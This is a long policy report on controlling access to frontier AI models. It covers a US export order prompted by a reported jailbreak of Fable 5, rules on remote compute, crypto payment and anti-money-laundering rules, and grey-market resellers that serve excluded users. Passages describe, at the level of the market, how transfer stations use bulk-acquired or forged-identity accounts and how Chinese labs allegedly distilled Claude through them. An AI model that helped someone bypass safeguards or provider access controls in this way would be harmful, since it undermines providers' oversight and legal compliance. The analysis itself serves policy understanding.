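The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers had reportedly found one that gave Fable 5 users access to the cybersecurity abilities of Mythos, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed the danger. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

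The law firm Mayer Brown found some factual support for the worry that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the models, but no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Nationality was also a poor test of the danger, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a British hospital's security team would have lost a tool for defending the hospital.

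Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said the government that issued the order also favoured selling advanced chips to China. Ball said in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or an extreme form of national-security policy. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a "supply chain risk". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

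The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners", including their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The public still couldn't use Fable 5. That day, another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. That arrangement was voluntary, although the Anthropic order showed what the government might do if a company refused.

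On 30 June, the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. The letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also removed it for deemed exports. Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks in the models, work closely with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

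If the department revived the rule and gave companies several months to prepare, the companies would have less reason to shut everyone out. They could instead ask every user to prove their citizenship, which would end anonymous access to the models the rule covers.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The order also relied on a new interpretation of "export". When an engineer in Paris queries a model running in Virginia, the engineer receives text, but the model's parameters and source code stay in the data centre.

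For years, the Commerce Department took the view that a company doesn't export software by letting foreigners use it remotely, as long as they can't download it and don't receive source code or controlled technology. It set out this position in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the department applied similar reasoning to rented computing power. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy.

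The June letter treated API access as a "release" of the model that needed a licence. It relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubted that the department had this power. The older opinions were still on the department's website, and members of Congress were trying to pass a bill to give it authority over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if it already had that authority.

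The letter can also be read more narrowly. The department may have been worried about what these two models could produce, such as working code for a cyberattack, without meaning to claim power over all hosted AI. On that reading, a translation service would be unlikely to receive a similar letter, but a company selling an AI tool that finds software flaws might.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The withdrawal restored the company's access without settling that argument. A provider can't safely assume either that foreign users are outside export law or that it needs a licence to serve them.

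### Binding law: the computing rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with the chip rentals that Egan and Heim drew attention to in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says its rule brings remote access closer into line with the restrictions on shipping chips. BIS (2026) also says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

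The rule controls the chips, so it doesn't have to treat remote use as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed group includes China and Hong Kong. Under US export law, being aware of a high probability that something is true can count as knowing it, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

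Computing becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

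989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758

A data centre would therefore cross the threshold when it provided its 759th H100 to the companies concerned. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would reach it. For Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000 TPP each, the limit would be around 330 chips.

A person buying chat queries uses far less computing power than the threshold. Their question might run for a few seconds on a server with eight H100s, which handles other people's questions at the same time. Even having that server to themselves all year would amount to only about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the threshold. The rule is also about supplying companies, so it gives a provider no reason to ask an individual user, such as a student in Ohio, for a passport.

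The threshold matters much more to AI developers. TPP measures speed, but the amount of work a company can do also depends on how long it keeps the chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The threshold therefore leaves room for smaller models and much ordinary business use, but not for training a leading model at a competitive pace.

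Companies can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings. The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources and work as one system. Two linked sites that each provided 400 H100s to Chinese companies would have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, although each would be well below the threshold on its own. The rule also applies if a data centre changes customers after the chips arrive. An operator that bought 2,000 chips to serve Indonesian banks could need a licence before renting them to a company from Beijing.

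Data centres that were already providing this much computing to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The department is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

The rule makes it harder to serve large cloud customers anonymously, because a supplier has to know where a customer's ultimate parent company is. An unusual payment could also raise suspicion. The department's long-standing advice to exporters lists as a warning sign a customer's willingness to pay cash for a very expensive item that would normally be financed. An offer to pay bitcoin for a year's use of 800 chips would raise similar questions.

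The November rule also formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. US export law does have a new control on the chips behind a model.

### Binding law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates providers but does not require them to identify the users of an ordinary chatbot. Since August 2025, companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

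A provider might decide that restricting access is the best way to reduce a risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, includes limiting API access to vetted users as an example. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code. A company could vet users of a model with unusual biological or hacking abilities and leave its everyday chatbot open to anyone. Europe's data protection law makes vetting harder, because a company needs a legal basis for collecting identity documents and faces stricter conditions when it uses facial data to identify people.

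### Proposals to identify customers

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks on the largest computing customers. The US government would set the threshold with the industry's help and change it as the technology advanced. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim wanted other countries to adopt the same system, because a customer who objected to an American check could otherwise rent chips elsewhere.

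In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used, and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. Someone renting a server would have had to provide identification, but someone who only typed questions into ChatGPT would not. Cloud companies would have had to record each foreign customer's name, IP address and payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet address. For foreign customers who paid in bitcoin, these records would have directly linked their names to addresses on the public ledger.

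The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, at the end of his first term. The reports on AI training came from an order that President Biden signed in 2023. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the reports lost their legal basis. The 2021 order remained in force, so the department could still issue a final rule requiring the identity checks, but cloud companies have no duty to carry them out until it does.

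In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 export law so that the department could regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would give the department a stronger legal basis for orders that make people show a passport, though it wouldn't itself require this. Critics said in June that the department lacked such a basis.

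The GUARD Act would affect ordinary users much more directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025 to protect children from chatbots that encourage sexual conversations or self-harm. As introduced, the bill would require companies to make every chatbot user open an account and prove their age with a government ID or another reliable method. Typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Companies would also have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check.

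An age check doesn't have to reveal the user's name, but most current methods involve an identity document or an image of the user's face. Under the bill as introduced, ChatGPT and other chatbots that work without a login would have to require one for American users, including adults who have never paid.

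## Rules on cryptocurrency payments that reach AI services

Laws against money laundering mostly apply to companies that handle other people's money. A cryptocurrency payment for AI access can involve up to four kinds of company. The exchange that sells the coins has to identify the buyer. A payment processor, which accepts coins on a merchant's behalf and pays out ordinary money, has to identify the merchant. A stablecoin issuer has to identify people who buy tokens directly from it or redeem them, but most holders get their tokens elsewhere. The merchant selling the AI access usually doesn't have to identify anyone under these laws, although sanctions law still applies to it.

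Most countries follow standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. FATF's 2021 guidance covers businesses that exchange, transfer or hold crypto for others. A payment from a wallet the user controls to one the merchant controls doesn't involve any such business. FATF calls these wallets "unhosted" and the EU calls them "self-hosted".

### The travel rule

Under the travel rule, a company that sends money for a customer must give details of the payer and payee to the company that receives it. The rule began with bank transfers, and FATF extended it to crypto in 2019. The details don't appear on the public ledger. If an exchange customer sends bitcoin to a merchant's processor, the exchange gives the processor the customer's name in a separate message. The processor doesn't have to pass the name on to the merchant.

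| Rules | When the full details must travel | Smaller transfers |
|---|---|---|
| FATF | Above $1,000 or €1,000, if a country chooses to set a minimum | Names and wallet addresses, normally unchecked |
| United States | From $3,000 | No details need to travel |
| European Union | Any amount, if a crypto company is involved | No exemption |

FATF's standard also uses the $1,000 figure in a separate rule, which requires crypto companies to check the identity of one-off customers whose transactions exceed that amount. Someone who opens an exchange account is a continuing customer, so the exchange checks their identity however little they buy.

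The European Union's 2023 regulation on transfers requires an exchange that sends cryptocurrency for a customer to include the customer's name, account number and ledger address. The exchange must also send either the customer's postal address, identity document number and customer number, or their date and place of birth. A receiving company that doesn't get the required details must decide whether to accept, reject or suspend the transfer.

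In 2025, FATF changed the sender information it requires for cross-border payments. Payments above $1,000 must now include the sender's name, address and date of birth, according to A&O Shearman's *FATF updates standards on payment transparency*. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the minimum information required no longer includes a national identity number.

The travel rule is harder to apply when one side uses a self-held wallet, because no company on that side can send or receive the details. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2021), FATF left these transfers out of the rule in 2019 but partly included them in 2021. In the EU, an exchange must collect details of both sides, usually by asking its customer, but it doesn't normally have to verify the details of the person using the wallet. If a transfer exceeds €1,000, the exchange must check whether the wallet belongs to its customer.

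The EU regulation exempts "person-to-person" transfers, which it defines as transfers that don't involve a crypto company. Despite the name, these include payments to businesses that manage their own wallets. The European Commission had until 1 July 2026 to assess whether transfers involving self-held wallets needed further restrictions.

Many countries have adopted the travel rule but not yet enforced it. In a survey by FATF (2026), 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83%) had passed the necessary laws, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued findings or taken action against any company over the rule. If an exchange in one of these jurisdictions sends no details about the payer, the company receiving the payment may know only the address it came from.

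### Anonymous accounts and privacy coins in the EU

From 10 July 2027, the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation will ban banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous accounts or offering accounts that hide transactions through "anonymity-enhancing coins". The best-known of these coins is Monero, whose ledger conceals addresses and amounts.

The ban doesn't stop people from holding Monero in their own wallets or AI resellers from accepting it. But customers won't be able to buy it from an EU exchange, and resellers won't be able to sell it there for euros, so both would need to trade elsewhere.

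The ban also covers accounts that allow "increased obfuscation of transactions", which could affect some bitcoin services. An ecash mint run as a business in the EU would probably count as a crypto company, and its use of blind signatures would then be hard to reconcile with the ban. The regulation doesn't mention ecash, so regulators or courts may have to decide whether the ban applies to it.

The regulation also restricts anonymous payments by prepaid card. Banks that process card payments for merchants will have to refuse anonymous prepaid cards issued outside the EU, unless the Commission makes an exception for low-risk cards.

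Exchanges must keep identity records for five years after a customer leaves, and authorities can extend this by up to five more years. An investigator could therefore still find out who bought the coins long after the AI provider has deleted the prompts the coins paid for.

### Stablecoin issuers in the United States and elsewhere

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on payment stablecoins, in July 2025. It treats approved issuers as financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act. They must identify their customers, report suspicious activity, comply with sanctions and be able to freeze tokens. The law takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

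Two Treasury offices are writing the rule that will apply these duties. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) deals with money laundering, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) deals with sanctions. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Crypto's Dirty Money Problem* (Greytak and Burkhart, 2026), a report from the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S.

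Someone who pays for AI in USDC usually isn't a customer of Circle, the company that issues it. Greytak and Burkhart want Congress to make issuers monitor how their tokens are used after the first sale. They argue that issuers can often see suspicious transfers and freeze the tokens involved. An issuer would still see only the blockchain addresses of most holders, so it could flag a payment to an AI reseller without knowing who made it.

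FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) similarly recommends that countries consider requiring stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens they have already sold, and to check the identity of anyone who redeems them. It quotes an estimate by the tracing firm Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025.

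FATF also suggests allow-lists, which permit a token to move only between approved addresses. Hong Kong lets new issuers start with an allow-list. If an issuer had to identify a wallet's owner before approving the wallet, the owner could no longer use the issuer's token to pay an AI company anonymously, even from a self-held wallet.

Singapore puts more of the burden on exchanges. Among other measures, it expects them to let customers send coins only to wallets the customers own. A customer couldn't pay a reseller directly from the exchange, but could move the coins to their own wallet and pay from there. The exchange would know who owned that wallet but not what the customer later bought.

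Mainland China prohibits all virtual asset activities, including those involving stablecoins. Its central bank runs a platform that labels wallets and traces transfers between them. Someone there who pays a foreign AI reseller in stablecoins may therefore face trouble with the authorities as well as with the AI provider.

Rules for issuers also work only if people use tokens from issuers that obey the rules. After an issuer froze over $29 million held by a Cambodian financial group linked to money laundering, the group launched its own dollar token and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

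The share of this activity that involves ordinary purchases is unknown. In FATF's July survey, 58 of 66 jurisdictions rated payments between self-held wallets as high risk, but FATF has not been able to produce definitive figures on how common these payments are.

### Mixing services and their developers

Some people use mixing services to break the link between the coins they receive and the coins they spend. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a mixer on Ethereum. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The sanctions barred Americans from using the mixer, even for lawful payments.

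In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury could not block some of Tornado Cash's smart contracts under the law it had used. These contracts were immutable, meaning that nobody could change or control them, so the court held that they were not "property". The Treasury lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025.

Despite the ruling, a jury in August 2025 convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could try him again on those. Storm's request that the judge overturn the conviction was still pending at the end of 2025.

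Prosecutors also charged Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, the developers of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in CoinJoin service. Both pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to operate a business that transmitted criminal proceeds. That November, a court sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four.

Both cases raised the question of whether someone can transmit money without holding it. Neither Tornado Cash's developers nor Samourai's could spend their users' coins. FinCEN's 2019 guidance said that supplying anonymising software does not make someone a money transmitter, but accepting and passing on other people's funds does. Prosecutors argued that the developers went beyond publishing software and ran businesses that moved money, and that a business can legally count as a money transmitter without controlling the coins.

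The Justice Department narrowed its policy while these cases were under way. In April 2025, it said it would stop pursuing mixing services for their users' actions. In August, a senior official said the department would not bring new charges of this kind against developers of truly decentralised software that never held users' money. A later administration could reverse that policy. Greytak and Burkhart want Congress to give the Treasury clear authority over mixers while protecting people who only publish code.

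None of this makes it a crime in the United States to use a mixer to pay for AI with lawfully earned money. But FATF lists mixing as a risk factor, and an exchange or processor may ask where mixed coins came from or refuse them.

### When a merchant becomes a financial business

A company selling AI access normally falls outside FATF's definition of a virtual asset service provider because it accepts payment for its own service and doesn't move money for anyone else. US rules similarly don't treat a business as a money transmitter if it accepts and transmits funds only as part of selling something other than money transmission.

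A reseller could lose this exemption by adding features to its prepaid accounts. It would be exchanging currencies if customers could deposit USDC and withdraw dollars, and it would resemble a payment company if they could send their balances to each other. A seller of blind-signed AI credits could lose the exemption in the same way. If it accepts the credits only for its own service, it is much like a shop selling gift vouchers, but if it lets holders redeem them for cash, it is closer to a bank.

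The rules apply less clearly to the facilitators that carry out x402 payments. Facilitators can't redirect the payer's money, but FATF's guidance covers businesses that "actively facilitate" transfers for others, so some countries might regulate facilitators that other countries would not.

### Sanctions apply to merchants too

US sanctions apply to all American companies, not just financial businesses. The sanctions bar most dealings with people and companies on OFAC's list and many dealings with places such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company that didn't know its customer was off limits. In 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Even a $20 sale could therefore expose a merchant to a $378,000 penalty, although OFAC usually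 settles for much less.

OFAC has enforced sanctions over small cryptocurrency purchases. In 2021, BitPay, an American payment processor, agreed to pay $507,375 for processing 2,102 payments from buyers who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The payments totaled about $129,000, or roughly $61 each. BitPay had checked its merchants against the sanctions list but had not used the information it held about buyers' locations, including some IP addresses. The same strict liability applies to merchants that take payment directly.

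EU sanctions are more lenient, since a company generally isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them.

American merchants don't have to collect passports to comply with sanctions, but they take a legal risk if they know nothing about their customers. If a merchant sells unlinkable credits and all its users connect through Tor, it can't tell whether any of them are in Iran. It might block Tor or require proof of location, although money-laundering rules require neither.

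### A $20 top-up, step by step

Suppose a customer in Berlin buys $50 of USDC from a licensed exchange and moves it to a self-held wallet. They then send $20 to a German reseller, which manages its own wallet and buys AI access from a provider.

| Step | Who must identify whom | What nobody has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer buys USDC | The exchange identifies the customer | Circle doesn't need to know who the customer is |
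| The customer moves it to their own wallet | The exchange records the customer's details and the wallet address | Whether the customer controls the wallet, as the amount is under €1,000 |
| The customer sends the reseller $20 | Nobody identifies anybody | The names of the customer and the reseller |
| The reseller adds $20 to the customer's balance | Nobody, under payment law | Who will use the balance |
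| The reseller pays the provider by card | The reseller's bank has already identified the reseller | Whose $20 helped to pay the bill |
| The reseller sells the USDC | The reseller's exchange identifies the reseller | The name of each customer, although the exchange may ask where the money came from |

Sanctions apply at every step. The provider may also require the reseller to check its users, but that duty would come from a contract or an access rule rather than payment law.

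If the reseller used an EU payment processor instead of its own wallet, the processor would have to identify the reseller and collect the payer's details, usually by asking the reseller. For a $20 payment, it wouldn't normally have to verify those details. In the United States, the travel rule wouldn't apply to such a small payment, but the processor would still need to know who its merchant is and comply with sanctions.

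Nobody has to identify the customer at the time of payment, but an investigator who traces the $20 back to the exchange can still get the customer's name there. If the customer had instead earned the USDC from a client who paid their wallet directly, there might be no exchange to ask.

### Lawful money and permitted users

Know-your-customer checks on payments are meant to establish whether the money is lawful, while a provider's access checks are meant to establish whether the person may use the model, so someone could pass one and fail the other.

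A software developer in Hong Kong who buys stablecoins with her salary would pass the payment check if a licensed exchange had seen her identity document and had no concerns about the money. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Hong Kong, so she still wouldn't be allowed to use their models there.

A security consultant in Ohio could pass an AI provider's identity check with his passport and a selfie, gain approval for its stronger cybersecurity functions, and then buy credits from a reseller with bitcoin he extorted from a hospital. The identity check would not detect the crime because it covers his face and passport but doesn't trace where his bitcoin came from.

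The two kinds of check overlap most on sanctions. If someone is on OFAC's list, an American company normally can't accept their money or provide them with a service, even if they earned the money lawfully. An exchange and an AI provider may therefore both check the same name against that list.

However, an AI provider can't rely on the exchange's check alone. The exchange doesn't know where its customer will be when they send a prompt, or whether they will share the account. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also bar exchanges from using the personal data they collect under it for commercial purposes, so an exchange that used those files to sell AI companies confirmation of its customers' ages or countries would probably break the law. It would need a separate legal basis and might have to collect the information again.

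## Resellers that hold the account and take the payment

A reseller has an account with an AI provider and sells other people access to it. The customer sends a prompt to the reseller, which submits it through its own account and passes back the answer. OpenAI doesn't accept cryptocurrency, but a reseller can take bitcoin from a customer and pay OpenAI by card. A reseller can also sell to people the provider excludes, because the provider checks the reseller's card, phone number and network address instead of the customer's.

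Suppose a lawyer in Ohio and a student in Shanghai buy from the same reseller. The provider sees one customer who asks about American contracts and Chinese exams. It can read both prompts but has no names to go with them. The reseller can also read the prompts, and it has each person's network address and some record of how they paid. Both people therefore rely on the reseller, which they may know nothing about, to protect their privacy.

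Researchers call these businesses proxies, relays, routers or shadow APIs. The businesses differ mainly in whether the provider has agreed to the resale.

| Type of reseller | Who has the contract with the provider | Who can read the prompts | What happens if the provider closes the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised aggregator | A named company with permission to resell | The aggregator and the provider | Customers lose that provider's models but have a company to ask for a refund |
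| Bitcoin gateway | The gateway's operator, or a larger reseller that supplies it | The gateway, its supplier and the provider | The gateway needs another supplier, and customers may lose their balances |
| Transfer station | Whoever opened the accounts, sometimes under another person's name | The station, any reseller in between and the provider | The operator switches to another account |

### Aggregators with permission to resell

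An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives software developers one account and one bill for models from many companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such documented channels from what it calls shadow APIs. A documented channel is a registered company that publishes its terms, discloses where it sends requests and serves only the regions the provider allows. A shadow API hides its supplier, sells in restricted regions and usually belongs to an individual who takes payment personally.

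A reseller can enforce or bypass access restrictions regardless of how customers pay. An authorised aggregator could accept bitcoin and still refuse customers in China, and a transfer station could serve only customers in China without accepting bitcoin.

When a provider has given an aggregator permission to resell its service, it can also ask the aggregator to ban a customer who breaks the rules, without cutting off the others. OpenAI now requires this kind of help from the services it approves, so an aggregator will usually keep its own customer accounts.

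### Gateways that take bitcoin without an account

PayPerQ and Routstr are small services built around bitcoin. PayPerQ sells access to models from several companies. A customer can add a small balance over Lightning and spend it question by question, without giving a name or email address. PayPerQ still has to charge each question to a balance, so it can link the questions paid for from the same one.

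Routstr is an open-source project that lets independent operators sell access for Cashu ecash. The customer's software sends a token with each request, and the operator redeems it and returns any unspent amount. A customer can send each question to a different operator, which spreads the record of their questions among them, but each operator can still read the prompts it handles.

Neither service needs the model's provider to accept bitcoin. The operator may run an open-weight model on its own machine, with no provider involved. To offer Claude or a GPT model, the operator needs an account with the provider or an aggregator, and that company sees the gateway's account and the text of the prompts. A customer who types their own name into a question to such a model gives it to at least two companies.

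The gateway takes most of the business risk. If its supplier closes the account because of one customer's request, the gateway can no longer serve any of its customers. Like a seller of unlinkable credits, it may be unable to stop the offending customer from returning. Customers risk losing their prepaid balances.

Little independent evidence exists on how well these gateways work. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one of the most careful tests of resellers, covered only services that had an English interface and took cards or PayPal, so it excluded any that required cryptocurrency.

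### Transfer stations and their suppliers

Researchers know more about the Chinese market. Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described it in the newsletter ChinaTalk. According to Qian (2026), a transfer station is a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to a provider such as Anthropic as if they were its own. Its customers include professors, students, hobbyists, software developers and companies that use it for internal work.

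Few operators run the whole business themselves. Merchants open or acquire AI accounts in bulk, using phone numbers and bank cards from other specialists. Some suppliers pass identity checks with forged documents or with the help of people who lend their identities. The transfer station buys these accounts, spreads its customers' requests among them and collects the money. Some customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

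This division of labour makes the market hard to shut down. If Anthropic bans a transfer station's accounts, the merchants still have other accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian writes that the supply chain can set up a replacement within hours.

Transfer stations are also cheap. Qian found that they usually charged 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, for use that would cost $1 at official prices. Discounts generally ran from 70% to 90%. These low prices need explaining, since people pay extra for most smuggled goods and excluded users might be expected to do the same.

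Flat-rate subscriptions partly explain the low prices. Anthropic sells a $200 monthly plan whose full allowance would cost far more at API prices, and transfer stations divide a single plan among several customers. If the allowance would cost $2,000 through the API, a station that sold all of it at 1 yuan per dollar would collect 2,000 yuan (about $280), leaving about $80 before other costs. Other stations use free trial credits, other people's unused allowances, or discounts meant for universities and companies. Some accounts come from stolen or fraudulent cards and may cost the operator almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish how common they were.

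If it charged 5% of the official price, the station in this example would collect only $100 from its $200 plan. Qian suspects that operators who charge so little make money by substituting cheaper models, overstating customers' usage, or selling records of their conversations.

Chinese law doesn't permit this trade either. AI services in China need a government filing and a security assessment. Transfer stations have neither, but small ones mostly go unpunished. Qian thinks the Chinese government has little desire to stop its developers from using advanced American models.

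Qian's account draws on informal conversations, public discussions and desk research. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes the evidence as largely interviews and circumstantial material, some of it unverified. This kind of research is useful for showing how a market works, since sellers advertise openly and describe their methods to customers, but it can't reliably show how big the market is or how often sellers cheat.

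The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the size of this market by scanning the internet for servers that run the necessary software. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. Almost all of the first 10,867 ran one of two open-source programs from the same developer. They were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down most of the market.

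These figures count servers rather than businesses. One operator may run dozens, and colleagues sharing a subscription could use the same program. However, the traffic confirms that many people in China use these servers. Team Cymru saw connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong to one cluster of 304 servers, mostly hosted in the United States. These addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days.

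### The trade in accounts

The same investigation found people selling ready-to-use accounts. The newer of the two programs had 26 commercial sponsors in September 2026. Fifteen sold access to models, two sold accounts with AI services, and seven sold connections that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Team Cymru believes the account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also steal login details.

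Okta, which sells identity-management software, describes similar sellers in *Free tokens for sale*. It found that many don't ask buyers for personal information, and that some offer customer support if the provider shuts an account down.

Identity checks raise the value of accounts that have already passed them. They also make those accounts riskier to buy, because the provider may repeat the check. Anthropic has reviewed some users a second time, and a buyer can't take a live selfie that matches a stranger's passport. The buyer must also trust the seller not to reclaim the account or sell it to someone else.

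### How customers pay

According to Qian, transfer stations mostly take payment through WeChat and Alipay, China's two main payment apps. These payments are not anonymous, because both companies must verify the identity of their payment users in China. A customer in Shanghai who pays this way is hidden from Anthropic but not from the payment company, the Chinese authorities or, in many cases, the seller.

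Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, as well as ordinary money. This is the best available figure on cryptocurrency.

That figure doesn't measure how much of the money moves in cryptocurrency. A transfer station would count among the 40 even if one customer in a thousand paid in stablecoins and the rest used WeChat. 方 (2026), in *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, reports the survey's result correctly in the text, but the headline misstates it as 40% of transactions. The sample of 100 is also fairly small, so even if Chainalysis had picked the services at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

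方 adds that these payments often go through companies that hold customers' coins or process payments for merchants. This makes it harder for an outsider to match a buyer with a seller on the public ledger, though the company in the middle has its own records.

Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspected were Chinese-owned rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. It suggests that customers were hurrying to get the new abilities, but says its data can't confirm the cause. Developers everywhere try new models when they come out, so a rise in payments doesn't show whether the buyers wanted to copy a model or just use it.

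Chainalysis sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, including to governments, so it benefits if people see these payments as a security problem that tracing can solve. It also describes the exclusion of Chinese users as a US government ban, although the rules that keep ordinary people in China off Claude and ChatGPT come mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither point makes the count of 40 services wrong, but both are reasons to be careful with the company's account of why the market matters.

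Cryptocurrency can also fund the payment to the provider. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Economist, describes payment cards that draw on a cryptocurrency wallet. The cardholder holds stablecoins, and the merchant receives an ordinary Visa or Mastercard payment. Some card companies checked their customers' identities poorly or not at all, and a few advertised this. The Economist found people using such cards to get Chinese customers access to Claude and ChatGPT. The provider may not know that cryptocurrency was involved, since its records show only a card.

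### Copying models through resellers

Transfer stations became a national-security issue because Chinese AI companies allegedly used them for distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One network of resold accounts managed more than 20,000 at once, mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

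Anthropic later made larger accusations against Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that develops the Qwen models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. According to China Money Network, Anthropic raised the number to 151 million in September and said virtual cards had funded some of the accounts. The two figures may overlap.

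| Accusation | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,200 |
| Alibaba, September 2026 | 151 million | 5,000 | About 30,000 |

An average of 670 exchanges per account would not stand out, since a programmer using Claude every day could pass that in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow ability. It noticed that DeepSeek's accounts coordinated the timing of their requests and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

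The resellers didn't keep these customers anonymous. Anthropic says it used request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt) to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't say what the metadata contained. A reseller replaces the customer's account and network address with its own, but this evidence suggests other identifying details can still reach the AI provider.

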